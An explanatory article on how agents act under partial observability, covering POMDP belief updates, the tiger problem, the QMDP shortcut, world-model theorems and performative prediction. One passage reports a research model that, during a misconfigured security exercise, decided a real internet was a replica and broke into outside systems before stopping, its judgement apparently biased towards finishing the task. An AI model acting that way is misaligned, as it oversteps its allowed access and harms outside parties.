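# Modelling an agent's effect on its environment in belief-based decision making

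## How an agent chooses actions from beliefs about a world it partly sees

Belief-based decision making is the standard account in artificial intelligence, and in much of economics, of how an agent acts when it cannot see everything that matters to its choice. The agent forms beliefs about the hidden part of its world, estimates the likely results of each available action, and takes the action with the best prospects. The account applies to a robot navigating with unreliable sensors and to an inspector deciding when to close a bridge and look for cracks. In such cases the agent's behaviour also changes the world it holds beliefs about, and critics complain that the usual decision rules serve the agent's own utility and neglect its effects on its surroundings.

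In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it observes and acts on, and a state is a full description of the environment at one moment. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but when it tries to move it sometimes stays put or goes too far, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to it. After a while it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance of the fifth. Here, "belief" means a probability distribution over states, which can represent this uncertainty in a way that a single best guess can't.

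A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every belief or history of observations and actions. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. In models that run over many steps, it is usually received in parts, called rewards. The decision function is the procedure that turns beliefs and utilities into a chosen action. Hogg and Jennings observe in *Socially Rational Agents* that designers have traditionally built this function to maximise individual utility. Under this principle, called individual rationality, the agent chooses the action that maximises its own expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

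The classical reason for ranking actions by their average utility, rather than by their best or worst case, is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) restates in *Math for AI Safety*. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries over outcomes, and its preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that tiny changes in probability never abruptly reverse a preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. Then there is a utility function such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent cares about. It also assumes away the amount of calculation required, which turns out to be large.

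### The partially observable Markov decision process

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which came into artificial intelligence from operations research. It has six parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the environment.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent.
- T, the transition model. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
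- R, the reward function. R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect at once from taking action a in state s.
- Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive.
- O, the observation function. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o when action a has just led to state s′.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T and R, that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so knowing earlier states as well would not improve the forecast. Running the model also requires a starting belief and a discount factor, explained below.

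The observation function O separates a POMDP from the simpler Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) traces partial observability to two sources. Different states may produce the same sensor reading, as when two corridors look alike, or one state may produce different readings because the sensor is noisy. O can represent both. For a sensor that is right 80% of the time, O assigns probability 0.8 to the correct reading and 0.2 to the wrong one. If the state is completely hidden, O assigns the same reading to every state with probability 1. O also depends on the action, so it can represent that only an inspection reveals anything about a bridge's condition.

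An agent in this position needs memory. Spaan shows why with an example that has two states, two actions and a single observation, so the agent can't tell the states apart by observing. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns a reward of 1, while the other action leaves it in place and earns −1. The rewarding action is different in each state. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could see the state would collect a total of 10. An agent that always repeats the same action gets at best −8, because it succeeds once and then fails at every later step. Choosing at random gives an expected total of 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, and it collects 8 even if its first action is the wrong one.

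### Updating the belief

Storing the entire past would work as memory, but the record grows without end. The belief is a compact substitute. If the agent computes it correctly, then nothing further in the history of actions and observations would improve its estimate of the current state. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o. Bayes's rule gives the new belief b′ in each state s′:

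b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right is the predicted probability that the agent is now in s′, before it takes the new observation into account. For each state s the agent might have been in, the probability b(s) of having been there is multiplied by the probability that the action led from s to s′. The factor O(o | s′, a) then raises the weight of states in which the observation was likely and lowers the weight of the rest. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent finally divides all the results by their total to make them add up to 1. That total is the probability the agent had assigned to the observation before making it.

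Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a row of four cells, numbered from west to east, with a goal in the third. The agent can tell only whether it is at the goal. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The agent starts with equal belief in the three non-goal cells. After one move east, the predicted probabilities for the four cells are 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The agent does not see the goal, so it rules out the third cell and rescales the others, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again and still does not see the goal, which gives 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent can now infer that it is probably against the eastern wall, even though the non-goal cells all look the same to it. This inference combines the known effects of its moves with its two failures to see the goal. From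 the moves alone, its belief in the easternmost cell would be only about 0.57.

### Choosing an action

The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps an endless sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight, as if the run had a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step.

Because the belief sums up the past, the agent can treat the belief itself as the thing that moves from step to step, and plan over beliefs as it would over fully visible states. The value V(b) of holding belief b and acting optimally from then on satisfies

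V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief that results from action a and observation o. The first sum is the reward the agent expects at once, averaged over the states it might be in. The second looks ahead. It runs through the observations that could follow the action, weights each by its probability given the present belief, and multiplies that by the value of the belief the agent would then hold. The best action is the one with the largest total.

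Although this reward depends on the agent's belief, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman argue in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that the agent cannot deliberately delude itself into believing it is in a good state, because the update rule determines what it believes. Their argument holds only if T and O are correct. In that case, the probabilities in the belief match how often the agent occupies each state, and the expected rewards are real ones. With a wrong model, the agent can follow every rule above and still be systematically mistaken. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination.

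Exact solutions also take a lot of computation. Cassandra and colleagues note that finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, and the exact methods they discuss can take time exponential in the size of the problem. Even listing the states can be impractical. In *On the Problem of Comparing Two Models for Rational Decision Making*, Parsons and Simari (2003) count the states for a simple grid on which an agent scores points by walking to holes that appear and vanish. A three-by-three grid has 4,608 states, and a five-by-five grid has more than 838 million. Approximate methods have since handled POMDPs with millions of states, so the equation above is best read as the standard that working systems approximate.

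### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues work through a problem small enough to solve by hand, at least in part. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 if it opens the safe door and loses 100 if it opens the tiger's door. It can also listen, losing 1 each time and hearing the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random and the problem starts again.

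With no information, the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the tiger being behind each door. Opening either door then has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so listening, which has a reward of −1, is far better. Suppose the agent hears a growl on the left. The prediction step leaves the belief unchanged because listening does not move the tiger, and the growl then raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, but an agent that acted on the most probable state would still open it.

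A second growl on the left raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Opening the right-hand door is now worth about +6.7. If the second growl had come from the right, it would have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5. If the agent had only one action left, opening would beat listening once the belief passed 0.90, which takes two growls from the same side.

When the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy that Kaelbling and colleagues found is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more growls on one side than on the other. A third agreeing growl would push the belief above 0.99 and the value of opening to about +9.4, but the extra listening would delay all the later rounds. From the problem's numbers, we can calculate that waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step on average, while waiting for a lead of three earns about 0.98. If the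 agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five.

The reward function does not reward knowledge itself. Listening only reduces the agent's reward at the time, but it is worth doing because it allows better choices later. The POMDP therefore needs no separate category for actions that gather information. Some rival accounts do add a bonus for expected information. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Levine presents alongside the utility-maximising view, a policy's score depends partly on how much the agent expects to learn from it.

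The problem also shows the agent accounting for its effect on the world. With exactly two steps to go, the best policy never opens a door first, however confident the agent is. Opening a door would send the tiger to a random side and make everything the agent had learned about its location useless, so the agent's best remaining action would be to listen. It does at least as well to listen first and then decide. This reasoning depends entirely on T, which specifies that opening a door moves the tiger.

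### Beliefs as sets of possible worlds

A designer may have no defensible estimate of the probability that an oncoming car is fast. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, represents belief without probabilities ("doxastic" means relating to belief). The framework is for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, which have to succeed whatever the environment does, so it models the environment as an opponent in a game. It uses ranked goals instead of a numerical utility.

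A belief in this framework is a set of alternative realities that the system currently considers possible. Each reality consists of a possible world and the states in that world where the system might now be. A possible world is a graph of states connected by the actions that lead from one to the next, so each reality includes a believed past and possible futures. A belief formation function assigns a belief to each history of observations, given a knowledge base of convictions that engineers built in or trusted sources supplied.

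In Rakow's running example, two cars approach each other in separate lanes. The autonomous car, called Ego, has the primary goal of avoiding a collision and the secondary goal of turning left across the other car's lane. If the other car is fast, it will clear the lane in time for Ego to turn. If it is slow, turning would cause a crash, so Ego should drive straight on. Ego cannot observe the other car's speed or position, but it can see the car's colour and is convinced that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. However, its colour sensor swaps red and blue whenever the cars are two or more tiles apart.

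Suppose the other car is blue and slow. From a distance Ego perceives red, believes that the car is fast, and plans to turn. The plan to turn and the plan to drive on both begin with one move forward, and after that move the cars are close enough for the sensor to work. Ego now perceives blue. It revises its belief about the past as well as the present, concluding that the car was blue and slow all along, and drives on. The early mistake does no harm because Ego corrects it before the two plans differ.

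Ego chooses an action by simulating its options in each reality it considers possible, using a world model that describes the effects of its actions and how the environment might evolve. It can decide for itself only if some strategy that does as well as any other in these simulations prescribes the same action in all of those realities. Rakow shows how this can fail with a variation in which Ego does not know whether it started one or two tiles along the road. Turning now may be right in one reality and driving on in the other, so Ego has no basis for a choice. In another variation, the colour sensor never recovers. An engineer could then program Ego to turn exactly when it believes the other car is slow. The two errors would cancel out and Ego would never crash, but whenever it turned, it would believe that a collision was coming. Rakow classes such a system as automatic, not autonomous,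 because its actions do not follow from the content of its beliefs.

In the tiger problem, no number of growls from one side rules out the tiger being on the other. A cautious agent that holds only a set of possible worlds, without probabilities, would therefore listen for ever unless its belief formation function at some point discarded the less likely world, and the designer would have to decide when. A POMDP agent can instead weigh a 97% chance that the tiger is on one side against a 3% chance that it is on the other. It must also update its beliefs by Bayes's rule, whereas Ego need not. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, requires a system to choose what it thinks will lead to the best result, but deliberately leaves open whether it forms its beliefs rationally. Such a system may believe that an object is red when its observations show blue, or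 that its actions have different effects from their real ones.

### Where the agent's effect enters

Both kinds of agent use a model of what their actions do. In a POMDP, the observation model O represents part of the agent's influence on its information, since what the agent observes can depend on the action it has just taken. Only the transition model T represents its influence on the world, as the effect of a single action in a given state on the next state. Longer-range consequences come from chaining these steps.

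Levine writes out the probability that such an agent assigns to a complete course of events. This is the probability of the starting state multiplied by three kinds of factor: the probability of each observation given the state, of each action given the history so far, and of each new state given the last state and action. The policy appears only in the action factors, so it changes how often the agent takes each action. T determines what follows from an action in the same way under every policy.

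T also stays the same throughout, while the belief changes at every step. An agent that does not know how its world works can still use the model by treating the unknown parameters of T as part of the hidden state and learning them. It then learns which fixed rule has applied from the start. In the tiger problem, for example, the tiger goes behind each door with probability 0.5 after every round, regardless of how the agent played earlier rounds.

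## What the standard model includes and what its critics say it leaves out

In 1997 Hogg and Jennings called the traditional decision function "solipsistic" (solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists). They doubted that maximising individual utility was the right principle for agents that work in a system with other agents. They proposed a more social rationality that balances the agent's needs against those of the whole system. Researchers have since tried such decision functions. Kalenka and Jennings, for example, did so with agents that unload lorries at a warehouse.

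In *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis raise a different concern, about systems that pursue their own goals in a shared environment, such as vehicle networks, energy grids and trading programs. They say these systems are unaware of their own impact on that environment and don't reason about what other systems might do to them. Their example is the 2010 stock market crash, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 36 minutes and which they attribute at least partly to unforeseen interactions between automated traders. Such interactions can also harm the agents themselves, because an agent that has learned to reach its goal alone may no longer be able to do so once others are acting in the same environment.

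The broadest criticism comes from Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), who argue in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* that mainstream AI lacks the capacity for reflection. An adult playing chess with a child uses this capacity when they consider what the child understands and how an easy win would affect the game, and choose their moves accordingly instead of just looking for the strongest one. Lewis and Sarkadi cite an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender when it assessed candidates for technical jobs. A human recruiter could at least have asked whether the results were fair, but the tool had no way to check this and so could not stop itself.

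Lewis and Sarkadi compare their proposal with a standard textbook design, the critic agent, which can improve at its task by learning from feedback on its performance. No part of this agent checks whether an action suits the wider situation, so they would add a layer that does. In its simplest form, the layer contains models of the agent and of others, uses them to predict what would happen if the agent took a proposed action, and can block the action. More advanced versions learn these models from experience, propose several courses of action (including safe ways to disengage), and express what they have learned in new terms. The architecture is a sketch, and several of its parts remain research problems.

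### Two claims in one complaint

These critics make two claims that are easily confused. One is about whose welfare the agent counts, which a POMDP represents in the reward function R. The other is about what the agent predicts about its own effects, which depends on the transition model T and the observation model O. An agent can have the right reward function and still predict its effects wrongly, or the reverse.

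Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call an agent "grounded" in an environment if it correctly predicts the effects that each decision open to it would have. Their definition doesn't mention whether the agent cares about those effects.

Suppose a computer controls the irrigation pump on a farm. Extra pumping would raise the farm's harvest by 10 units, but it would also have a 90% chance of drying up a neighbour's well. Losing the well would do the neighbour 30 units of harm, so the expected harm is 27 units. The table shows what four versions of the controller would do and the value each assigns to pumping.

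| | Predicts the effect on the well | Assumes pumping doesn't affect the well |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only its own harvest | Pumps (10) | Pumps (10) |
| Counts the neighbour's loss equally | Holds back (10 − 27 = −17) | Pumps (10) |

The selfish controller with the accurate model predicts the harm to its neighbour, but this does not change its choice. The benevolent controller with the blind model would hold back if it predicted the harm, but its T does not link the pump to the neighbour's well. Adding that link would be enough to fix the benevolent controller, while the selfish one needs a reward function that counts harm to the neighbour. A selfish controller with a blind model needs both changes.

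Three of the four controllers pump, so a neighbour whose well has run dry can't tell from the pumping alone whether the cause was selfishness or ignorance. Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can't work out from an agent's behaviour alone how harmful or fair the agent believes its decisions are, even if the agent is grounded and competent.

Hogg and Jennings focus mainly on the rows of this table, since their remedy is to change what the agent values. Barnes and colleagues focus mainly on the columns, and their argument would apply even to designers who cared only about their own system's success, because a trading program that can't predict its effect on the market may lose its owner's money. Lewis and Sarkadi criticise both. Their recruiting tool did not represent fairness as a goal or model how its recommendations would affect the people it assessed.

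### What a POMDP can answer

A defender of the standard model has a good reply to much of this criticism. The water level can be part of the state, and T can include the effect of pumping on it. The neighbour's harvest can be part of R, because expected-utility theory doesn't restrict what an agent's utility can depend on. If the controller ignores the water level or the neighbour's harvest, the fault is in the POMDP its designers built, not in the framework.

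A POMDP agent checks the consequences of its actions before it acts, and its value equation already includes much of the what-if reasoning that Lewis and Sarkadi want. Their complaint applies more strongly to a neural network that maps inputs directly to outputs, as the recruiting tool presumably did, than to an agent that plans.

The same equation accounts for the effect of an action on the agent's own information, which is why the agent in the tiger problem accepts a penalty to listen. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, analysed such effects in a series of papers on "dual control" in 1960 and 1961. A controller that doesn't fully know the system it is controlling can use its actions to direct the system towards a target and to investigate how the system responds. Often a single action has to do both.

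Suppose a room is 10 degrees from its target temperature. Each unit on a control knob shifts the temperature by one degree, but the controller assigns equal probability to either direction. The penalty after each step is the square of the remaining error. Turning the knob by u units leaves an error of either 10 + u or 10 − u, so the average penalty for that step is 100 + u², which is smallest when u is zero. A controller that looks only one step ahead therefore leaves the knob alone. This gives it no information about the direction, so it does the same at the next step, and the total penalty over the two steps is 200.

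Now suppose the controller plans two steps ahead. If it first turns the knob by one unit, the error becomes 11 or 9, giving an average squared error of 101, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. But the controller can then measure which way the temperature moved and remove the error completely at the second step, so the total over both steps is still 101. With a perfect thermometer, an even smaller turn would be enough. With a noisy one, the turn has to be large enough for its effect to stand out from the noise, and the controller must weigh the extra error from a larger turn against the value of a clearer measurement.

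If the hidden state includes the unknown direction of the knob, a POMDP can handle this trade-off the same way it handles how long to listen for the tiger.

### What a shortcut loses

Because exact planning is so expensive, practical systems often use shortcuts, and a shortcut can discard an effect that the full model includes. One of the simplest is the QMDP rule, which Michael Littman, Anthony Cassandra and Leslie Kaelbling introduced in 1995. The agent first solves an easier problem in which it can always see the state. This gives a number Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with full sight. It then averages these numbers over its actual belief b:

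Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

and takes the action with the highest average. The rule respects the agent's present uncertainty, but it assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one step. If that were true, there would be no reason to pay for information, because it would arrive for free whatever the agent did.

Adding a "wait" action to the tiger problem shows what can go wrong. Waiting carries no penalty, leaves the tiger where it is and reveals nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that could see the tiger would open the safe door at every step and gain 10 each time, for a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. If those rewards start one step later, they are worth 0.95 × 200 = 190 now. With even odds on the two doors, QMDP therefore assigns a value of 190 to waiting, 190 − 1 = 189 to listening, and 190 − 45 = 145 to opening a door, so the agent waits. Because waiting reveals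 nothing, the belief and the three values are the same at the next step, and the agent waits for ever and earns 0.

The correct values, which take account of how much the agent will really know later, look quite different:

| Action at even odds | Value under QMDP | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 190 | 18.4 |
| Listen | 189 | 19.4 |
| Open either door | 145 | −26.6 |

An agent that listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other needs about 2.7 listens a round, and its average reward is about 4 a round after subtracting the penalties for listening. QMDP does harm by assigning the same future value to waiting and listening. It also overestimates the value of every action because it assumes the state will be fully observable from the next step on, but the overestimation alone would do no harm.

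Without the wait action, QMDP follows the best policy for this problem, which is to listen until one side leads by two growls. But the agent listens only because listening carries the smallest penalty of any way to put off opening a door, and in this version listening also happens to be informative. A designer who tested QMDP only on the original problem could easily conclude, wrongly, that it accounts for the value of information. The shortcut is reasonable where observations arrive regardless of what the agent does. Where the agent has to act to get them, its designer needs to check whether another action has a smaller penalty than observing.

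### Whether a capable agent can do without a model

Many agents have no explicit transition model. A "model-free" agent learns from experience which actions tend to work in which situations, without learning to predict what comes next. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour was possible without internal representations, because the world is its own best model. If he is right, an agent might become very capable while remaining blind in Barnes and colleagues' sense.

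Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this has a limit. They consider an agent that accepts goals and acts on them. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and it may offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

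Their theorem is that such an agent's policy determines an approximate transition model. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on observing the agent's choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Both require it to return to s ten times and take action a each time. Under one option, at most r of the ten attempts may end in s′, and under the other, more than r must. The options begin with different actions, so the agent's first action shows which it has picked.

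A competent agent picks the more likely option. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes in ten is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. The agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is six, and on "at most r" when r is seven. The experimenter can infer from this switch that about seven attempts in ten succeed. More attempts give a finer estimate. If the agent sometimes chooses badly, the switching point is harder to locate, which is why δ appears in the bound.

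The bound applies even to fairly poor agents. If an agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent at goals of depth up to 101, its policy still determines a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. At depth 10,001, the error falls to 0.01. The bound is less informative about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the same agent at depth 101 has an error bound of about 0.02, so its behaviour is compatible with the event being impossible. An agent can thus be broadly competent and still fail to model an unlikely consequence of its actions, which is a large gap for anyone worried about accidents.

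Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The models recovered from the agents were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

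The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all one-step goals without its policy containing any information about the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but not how likely. The theorem also does not apply to an agent that is good at one narrow task. A trading program or a recruiting tool can do its job well without being able to pursue arbitrary sequences of goals, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt what Barnes and colleagues or Lewis and Sarkadi say about such systems.

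The theorem's other assumptions matter at least as much here. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees them fully, and its policy is deterministic. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible damage, and the transition probabilities must stay the same over time. The theorem therefore shows that a general agent's policy contains a fixed T when a fixed T fully describes how the environment behaves. It can't show that the agent knows how the world would respond to a change in its policy, because the theorem assumes there is no such response.

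Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of these assumptions. The theorem now covers agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. At one half or above, an agent could toss a coin between the two options every time and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully see the state. This second result is weaker than it sounds, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without ever knowing that it has. In the proof, the best policy after the first move is to act at random until the required events have happened, which works only because nothing penalises delay. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without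 knowing the underlying world, for instance in an environment where every state looked the same.

An agent may also contain a model without using it. Richens and colleagues prove that the model's information is in the agent's policy, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan, let alone to consider a neighbour's well.

Designers increasingly build the model in anyway. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes learned models of how the world works and how actions influence it as a popular direction for building general agents. This makes Lewis and Sarkadi's picture of mainstream AI look somewhat dated. But according to the same introduction, a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. That is sensible engineering, but it means an irrigation controller can have a detailed model of its own fields and no model of the well next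 door.

### Accurate models and mistaken predictions

Even an agent with an accurate T can be wrong about its own effect, because its prediction also depends on what it believes about the current state. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a case in September 2026. A misconfiguration connected an internal research model to the internet during a security exercise that was meant to be offline. The model tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a full replica, and broke into outside systems before it realised its mistake and stopped. Anthropic thinks the model's reading of the evidence was biased towards continuing with the task, so this was probably not an innocent error. In POMDP terms, though, the fault was in the model's belief about which state it was in, since the same commands would have harmed nobody in a replica.

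Accuracy in one environment doesn't guarantee accuracy in another, either. Bellot and colleagues construct a medical example in which an AI system has learned the exact effect of each of two treatments on its patients' outcomes and blood pressure. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything the system has learned equally well. Under one, A works for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%. Under the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. A system that is perfectly grounded among its original patients could hold either model, and the two models would lead it to recommend opposite treatments.

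Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A transition model for one environment is weaker than a causal model. This becomes a practical problem if the agent itself changes the environment, because it may remove the conditions under which its model was accurate.

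### Effects outside a fixed transition model

Although T is the same under every policy, a designer can sometimes stretch it a long way by enlarging the state. If the tiger remembers which doors the agent has opened and hides accordingly, its memory can become part of the hidden state, and one fixed rule again describes what happens next. But the designer then has to know how the tiger learns, and the state may become too large to plan with. The trick also fails when the environment responds to what the agent would do, before it has done anything. Designers who rely on a fixed T, and on a reward function that covers only the agent's own interests, can miss the following effects:

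- The environment may adapt to the agent's policy. A navigation service that sends every driver down the same quiet road makes the road busy, and the travel times in its model stop being true.
- Other agents may learn from what the agent does. A poker player who always bluffs in the same position teaches the rest of the table to call.
- Someone may predict the agent. A lender who forecasts whether a borrower will repay sets the terms of the loan before the borrower has had a chance to repay or default.
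- The agent may do harm that its utility leaves out. Here T can be perfect, as it is for the selfish irrigation controller with the accurate model, and the omission is in R.
- The agent may change itself. A robot's battery level fits easily into the state, but the procedure by which the robot chooses its actions normally stands outside the model, so T has no entry for an action that damages or rewrites it.

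## Environments that adapt to the agent's policy

Suppose a firm sells q units of a good each week, at a total cost of q². It expects a price of m per unit and assumes that the price doesn't depend on how much it sells. Its expected profit is mq − q², which is highest at q = m/2. But the firm is large enough to affect the price, which is actually 12 − q.

In the first week the seller expects a price of 12, so it brings 6 units, and the price turns out to be 6. If it always expects last week's price to recur, it brings 3 units in the second week and gets 9, then brings 4.5 and gets 7.5. Its expectations run 12, 6, 9, 7.5, 8.25 and converge to 8. At that point the seller brings 4 units and earns 4 × 8 − 4² = 16. The price is 8 each week, as it expected, so it has no reason to change. A seller that knew its own effect on the price would maximise (12 − q)q − q² by bringing 3 units, which would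 sell at 9 and earn it 18.

If the cost is halved to q²/2, the best quantity at an expected price of m is m. The seller expects a price of 12 and brings 12 units, so the price falls to 0 and it loses the whole cost of 72. It then expects a price of 0 and brings nothing, so the price returns to 12 and the cycle repeats forever. If the seller expected a price of 6, the price would be 6, but it reaches that price only by starting there.

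| | Ignores its own effect | Counts its own effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost seller (q²) | Settles at 4 units and a price of 8, earning 16 | 3 units at a price of 9, earning 18 |
| Low-cost seller (q²/2) | Cycles between 12 units and none (would earn 18 if it could settle at 6 units) | 4 units at a price of 8, earning 24 |

A POMDP could represent either seller correctly if the designer wrote the true price into the reward function, because the price depends only on what the seller does that week. The standard model is harder to apply when the world responds to the agent's whole policy, and the seller is a simple introduction to such cases.

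### Beliefs that the agent's own data confirm

When the high-cost seller expects a price of 8, its belief is self-confirming. The belief fits all the data that the seller's own behaviour produces, but it is wrong about the price for quantities the seller never brings. For 3 units, the seller predicts a price of 8, but the true price is 9.

In 1993, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine used this idea to define self-confirming equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything the players' own behaviour lets them observe. Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, also requires correct beliefs about what others would do in situations that never arise. People who learn only from experience never observe those situations, so they may reach a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash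 equilibrium.

The seller could discover its mistake by experimenting. If it brought 3.5 units one week and 4.5 the next, the prices would be 8.5 and 7.5, and it would see that the price falls as its supply rises. This works only if the seller is willing to consider that explanation. If it is certain that the price varies randomly around a fixed average, it will use the data only to estimate that average. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) analyses agents like this one, whose set of hypotheses may leave out the truth. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given their belief, and the belief is the best fit among those the player considers possible. The best fit has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. The agent's actions affect the data it has to fit, so its belief and its behaviour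 must be worked out together.

For example, suppose the high-cost seller pays an extra transport charge of 6 per unit in half of all weeks. Expecting an average price of 9, it brings 4.5 units in ordinary weeks and 1.5 units in expensive ones. The prices are then 7.5 and 10.5, which average 9. No fixed price fits both kinds of week, but 9 fits best, so the seller is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. This time the data do contain evidence of the mistake, since the price is high whenever the seller brings little. The seller would notice this if it checked its forecast errors for patterns, but it never will if it only re-estimates the average. Esponda and Pouzo treat Nash and self-confirming equilibrium as special cases of Berk-Nash equilibrium in which the players' models are correctly specified.

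The best-known application is to a government. In *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), the economist Thomas Sargent considers policymakers who believe that they can lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In his model, only unexpected inflation has this effect, and the public comes to expect whatever the government does systematically. Suppose unemployment is 5% minus the amount by which inflation exceeds expectations, and the government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of the two rates. It aims for 5% inflation, the public expects 5%, and unemployment is 5%. Random shocks push inflation slightly above or below the target, and unemployment moves the other way by the same amount. A government that fits a line to these data concludes that unemployment equals 10% minus inflation. If that were true, cutting inflation to zero would raise unemployment to 10% and the sum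 of squares from 50 to 100, so 5% inflation looks like the best choice. But a steady policy of zero inflation would leave unemployment at 5% once the public expected it, and the sum would fall to 25.

More data of the same kind would not help this government. It correctly estimates the effect of surprise inflation from the random shocks, but it is wrong about what would happen if it changed its policy, because the public's expectations would change too. The seller can find its error by varying supply for a single week, whereas the government would have to adopt a new policy and keep to it until people came to expect it. The government's environment is therefore policy-dependent in a way that the seller's is not. In Sargent's simulations, a government that gives more weight to recent data sometimes escapes high inflation by accident. After a run of shocks, the trade-off disappears from its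 estimates, so it cuts inflation, but inflation later drifts back up.

### Performative prediction

Engineers who run predictive models often find that the data have shifted since training, so they retrain the model on the latest data, as the seller does each week. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when such retraining converges. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, as a navigation service's forecasts do when drivers follow them.

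Their main device is the distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters of the model in use, and D(θ) is the probability distribution of the data that appear once people have reacted to that model. For the seller, θ is the quantity q, and D(q) assigns probability 1 to the price 12 − q. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

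PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a change in the model alters both the loss on given data and the data. A performatively optimal model minimises this risk with both effects counted. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, with those data held fixed. For the high-cost seller, 4 units is stable and 3 is optimal. (Decision theorists have a related notion of a ratifiable policy, one that still looks best to an agent that knows it has adopted it.)

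It is much easier to check that a model is stable than that it is optimal. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability only requires retraining the model on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. Nobody can confirm that a model is optimal without knowing what data every other model would have produced.

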